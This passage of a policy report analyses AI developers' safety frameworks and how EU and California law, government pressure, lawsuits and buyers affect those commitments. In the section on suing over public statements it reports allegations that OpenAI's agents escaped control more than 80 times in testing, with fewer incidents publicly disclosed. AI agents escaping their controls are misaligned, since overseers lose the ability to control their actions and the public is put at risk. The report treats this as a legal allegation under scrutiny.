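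Other changes loosened the policy. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but in July it reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees. It explained that some details had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable security measure, but it also means fewer people can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

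In May, Anthropic made its higher biology threshold easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. The February wording covered a model that could "significantly help" a team of experts make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. The May wording lowered the required damage to roughly that of COVID-19, but required the model to be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist. In a short note, Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The close decision on Claude Mythos 5 in June might have gone the other way under the February wording, though the greater damage that wording required could also have kept the model below the threshold.

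### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other developers besides Anthropic also have safeguards that depend on what their competitors do. According to Zhu, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable protections. OpenAI listed this in its change log. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds compared with what competitors already offer. The previous version of its framework had no similar provision.

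These clauses respond to a real problem, since withholding one more model may do little to protect the public if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. But once one developer has released a poorly protected model, a second can relax its safeguards under its own clause, which gives a third more reason to do the same.

The Seoul commitments were supposed to help with this, because a company that knows its rivals will stop at a dangerous threshold has less to lose by stopping too. That only works if each company believes the others will stop. All three developers signed at Seoul and have since adopted or kept clauses that apply if others don't hold back.

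### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

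The policy doesn't appear to have required any of this. Anthropic had decided earlier that month that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold that now defines a highly capable model. Since April, however, the policy has included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its formal commitments don't cover, and the delay is consistent with it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the delay lasts 42 days, that is about 5 to 7% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which doesn't bind its competitors.

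The estimate supports Anthropic's argument that one company can't slow the field much by stopping alone. It doesn't measure what Anthropic's security and alignment teams could do with six extra weeks, which was the stated purpose of the delay. Anthropic could make that easier to judge by publishing, when training begins, a list of the work it completed during the delay and any conditions it had set for starting the run.

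## How laws, buyers and peers make a pledge harder to drop

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, no regulator or court intervened, because the promise had depended on the company's own word. Outsiders can make such promises harder to drop. Legislators can turn a promise into a legal duty, governments can pressure a company directly, and prosecutors can sue over misleading statements. Customers and competitors can also expect proof of good practice, though there is much less evidence that they do.

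### How the safety framework entered the law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives detailed guidance on those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding, so a company that leaves the code has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. However, the code says that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

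California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies directly to large developers of frontier models. Williams and Freund write that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU code. The table shows the overlap by comparing the voluntary clauses with the EU code and with California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, which contains SB 53's rules on frameworks.

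| Voluntary clause | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Give the regulator the full text within five business days of approving it | Publish it, carry it out and comply with it |
| Set thresholds (Seoul II) | Set measurable risk tiers, usually based on capabilities, including one the model has not reached | Describe the thresholds |
| Stop if risk is intolerable (Seoul IV) | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Describe how test results and safeguards enter the decision to release; no rule to stop |
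| Assign roles and resources (Seoul VI) | Define responsibilities at every level, from the board to operational teams | Describe internal governance |
| Explain changes (Seoul) | Keep a changelog of how and why the framework changed | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Report publicly (G7 action 3, Seoul VII) | Give the regulator a full report by the time of release; publish a summary if necessary | Publish a report by the time of release, which can be part of a system card |
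| Involve outsiders (Seoul VIII) | Give independent evaluators free access, with exceptions for models similar to safe ones | Describe the use of outsiders and disclose how far they took part |
| Protect model weights (G7 action 6) | Name the attackers the defences should stop, and meet that goal | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights |

The EU rule on stopping is firmer than the one agreed at Seoul. It covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, and the measure that contains it makes no exception for companies racing careless rivals. Anthropic has signed the EU code, so it has accepted a rule much like the one it removed from its own policy in February. The company still decides what counts as acceptable, but it must give the regulator a detailed justification, including the conditions under which its reasoning would fail.

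SB 53 has no such rule. Its main innovation is to require developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a broken promise can become a violation. However, a developer can rewrite the promise if it publishes a justification for any material change. As Zhu points out, neither California nor the EU requires a list of every commitment that changed, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's accounts of their February 2026 revisions still left out many changes. If SB 53 covers xAI, and xAI's unexplained June revision was material under the law, the company was required to publish a justification.

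The EU code and California's law also differ in who sees the evidence. Under the EU code, the regulator receives unredacted reports, with at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks, which could explain how Mistral can be a signatory without a public framework. California's law gives the public more information, and a developer that released a model and published the full safety results a month later, as Google did in 2025, would now risk breaking it.

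The EU code also goes further in shaping how a company is organised. One accepted way to meet its rules on responsibility is to have a senior executive who monitors severe risks and doesn't also run research or products. At least once a year, signatories must review whether they have followed their own frameworks, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. Anthropic published such a review voluntarily in 2024. The EU code makes these reviews a regular obligation, but signatories don't have to publish the results.

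Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta isn't on the European Commission's list of signatories, but the EU AI Act's duties still apply to it if its models are capable enough.

The G7's request for marks on AI-generated content has followed a similar path. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were in the first group to sign a separate EU code on marking. The duty to mark content is binding, and providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.

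New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it can't yet have changed much.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Gao, it can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to make changes and have a model taken off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to matter to its directors.

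The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, found the office very cooperative before August, but it now seems to expect companies to have their documents ready. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the recent incidents at AI developers as the first real test of the rules.

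Staffing may limit what the office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A team of that size can read reports and question weak reasoning, but it would struggle to repeat the tests on every major model. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it decide where to look.

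In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it when releasing a new coding model, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI denied the allegation. Even without a penalty, the law let an outside group compare a release with a published promise and allege a legal violation, whereas a year earlier the group could only have complained.

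Both systems are too new to judge how well the penalties work. The publication duties probably matter more for now, because the public can see whether a company meets them.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other rules, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice.

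Much of the content was familiar, including tiers of capability, protection for model weights and a process for handling incidents. SB 53 adds work around the document. When engineers want to change a test or safeguard it describes, the company has to decide whether the change is material. If it is, the company has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. The company also has to check its public claims about compliance, because the law bans materially false or misleading ones, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. If the company redacts a passage, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

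The law also covers models that the public never sees. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A team that once wrote such assessments when it had time now has to meet a regular deadline and write for a reader outside the company.

Anthropic's legal compliance framework covers more than its voluntary policy in some respects. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the framework covered cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats. Williams and Freund noted that two months later Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations from the voluntary policy.

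But changes to the legal document are harder to check. Zhu found that its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that the three earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosts it. Readers can see the changes Anthropic reports but can't compare the versions themselves. The voluntary policy usually has redlines that allow this comparison.

Keeping two documents also lets a company decide which of its promises the law will protect. SB 53's duty to comply applies to the framework a developer publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy has much weaker protection. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk still applies, but it doesn't stop a company from openly dropping the promise. In December Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Less than eight weeks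 after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave a long public explanation. That is consistent with its claim, which didn't rule out abandoning a commitment openly.

### EU law in reports on the G7 code

Law also influences the voluntary system. Hersey reports that the OECD analysed the first 20 reports on the G7 code and found that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their approach to governance. The organisations wrote those reports before the EU could fine anyone for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, which suggests that companies started preparing early.

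This is modest evidence, because companies have good reason to mention a law they must obey anyway, and citing it doesn't show that any engineer changed a test. But some companies named a source other than the G7 code for the practices in the reports, which makes it harder to credit the code with them.

The information companies report under the two systems increasingly overlaps. A comparison by the French safety group CeSIA, described in *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), found that 80% of the questions in the OECD's new questionnaire concern matters covered by EU rules. Of those, 58%, or a little under half of all the questions, aligned strongly or partially with the rules. A company that has collected evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it for the OECD. This makes it easier to continue reporting voluntarily, and it lets the public see material that might otherwise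 go only to the regulator.

### Early access for the US government

The United States relies less on written duties. The executive order of June 2026 describes early government access to leading models as voluntary and says it does not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement still works as licensing.

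The argument depends on what else the government did that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its best models will think carefully before refusing a voluntary test.

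The comparison with licensing fairly describes the pressure, but an ordinary licensing system usually has published criteria, a formal decision and some way to appeal. A company facing informal pressure may not know what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether officials objected to a dangerous ability or to something else.

Pressure from officials can clearly change a release, which few clauses in the voluntary codes have been shown to do. It is much less clear that this pressure makes companies keep their safety promises, because officials can delay a model that meets every threshold in its developer's framework or let through one that doesn't. The pressure also depends on the priorities of whoever is in office, so a company can't build a lasting procedure around it as easily as around a written rule.

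### Suing over public statements

A company can also face legal trouble over safety statements that no law required it to make. Consumer protection law prohibits deceptive business practices, and a promise that a company publicises and then ignores may be deceptive.

California's case against OpenAI relies partly on this idea. After the Hugging Face break-in, the state opened an investigation and demanded documents, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

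The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, an investigator with legal powers learned of about three times as many cases as OpenAI had disclosed publicly. No court has yet tested these allegations.

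The state cites its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, rather than SB 53, at the head of the complaint. The unfair competition law also prohibits unlawful practices, which could bring other laws into the case. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. That is much less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, though the total would depend on how the court counted violations. The state also wants a court order to stop the alleged practices. This request matters more for engineers because the order could govern how OpenAI runs its tests.

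The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is using similar powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded information from both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The inquiry is not a finding that either company did anything wrong.

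A company that is liable for its statements can reduce its exposure by promising less. Its lawyers may replace "we will test every model" with "we may test models where appropriate", or advise against publishing a policy at all. California's SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework and forbidding them to mislead people about their compliance, though they can still word the framework vaguely.

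### What customers ask for

Business customers could be powerful enforcers. They could require an OECD report, compliance with a safety framework, or a certificate under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. A developer that risked losing a large contract would feel the cost of a broken promise sooner than a regulator's fine.

The evidence that buyers make a pledge harder to drop is thin and comes mainly from sellers. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (Goldman, 2026) presents the OECD questionnaire as a commercial benefit. Goldman is an executive at Salesforce, a business software company that helped develop the questionnaire, so the article shows one participant's view, not what buyers demand. Anthropic lists external certifications among its voluntary commitments, which suggests that it expects somebody to value them. Some organisations also told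 the OECD that they had filed reports to reassure clients. A public tender or contract that required such a report or certification would be much stronger evidence.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, with assigned roles, risk assessments and regular reviews. The audit can expose a policy that nobody follows, which would make decoupling harder. But it doesn't establish that a particular model is safe or that the organisation chose a sensible threshold for biological weapons.

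Customers' interests also differ from the public's. A bank buying an AI service wants to know whether the service will leak client data or give wrong answers. It has little reason to pay more to a developer that tests whether its models could help someone cause a pandemic, because the bank would bear only a tiny share of that harm. Buyers are therefore more likely to strengthen promises on security, privacy and reliability than the promises made at Seoul on severe risks.

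### Standards set by competitors

Competitors influence one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose guidance covers topics like outside assessments and sharing information about threats. A safety team can cite this shared guidance when managers want to skip a step. But the Forum's members help shape the guidance they are supposed to follow, and membership didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

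The law could give this guidance more force than the Forum can. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. Samwald and colleagues define best practice in the EU code as what providers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. If the Forum's members all adopt a certain test, a company that omits it may have to explain why to a regulator.

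The same mechanism can also weaken accepted practice if most developers stop doing something expensive, such as long trials with human volunteers. The EU drafters guard against this by requiring "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, which should prevent the industry from settling for a method it knows is outdated. Regulators would still depend heavily on the companies to tell them what the state of the art is.

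### Whether law could lower ambitions

Some supporters of these laws worry that they could lock in poor methods. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to avoid both risks, because companies design their own methods and disclose the evidence while government bodies check the claims. Williams and Freund similarly argue that the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too soon, and Anthropic wants transparency rules that don't lock in particular techniques.

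This flexibility makes SB 53 unlikely to lock developers into current technical practice. A developer can quickly replace an outdated biology test, as long as it explains any material change to its framework. The EU code is more detailed, but it also allows other methods, and signatories must update their frameworks as the state of the art advances. The greater danger is that the format becomes permanent. Companies may keep writing thresholds because regulators expect them, even if thresholds turn out to be a poor way to manage the risk, as Anthropic has partly concluded.

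A different worry is that companies will do only what the law requires. In July 2025 Georgetown's CSET described the EU safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that might shape expectations worldwide. A minimum helps most with companies that were doing less, such as the Seoul signatories that never published a framework, but it also makes it easier for companies that were doing more to justify cutting back. SB 53 adds to the temptation because it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which makes ambitious promises legally riskier than modest ones.

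Anthropic's experience offers some support for this concern. The company separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises, then weakened some of those promises. But it did not cite SB 53 as a reason, and it also began publishing long risk reports. Williams and Freund note that these reports contain much the same information that companies are expected to give California and the EU in private. A company that must write the report anyway gains little by withholding it from the public, unless the contents would embarrass it or help a competitor.
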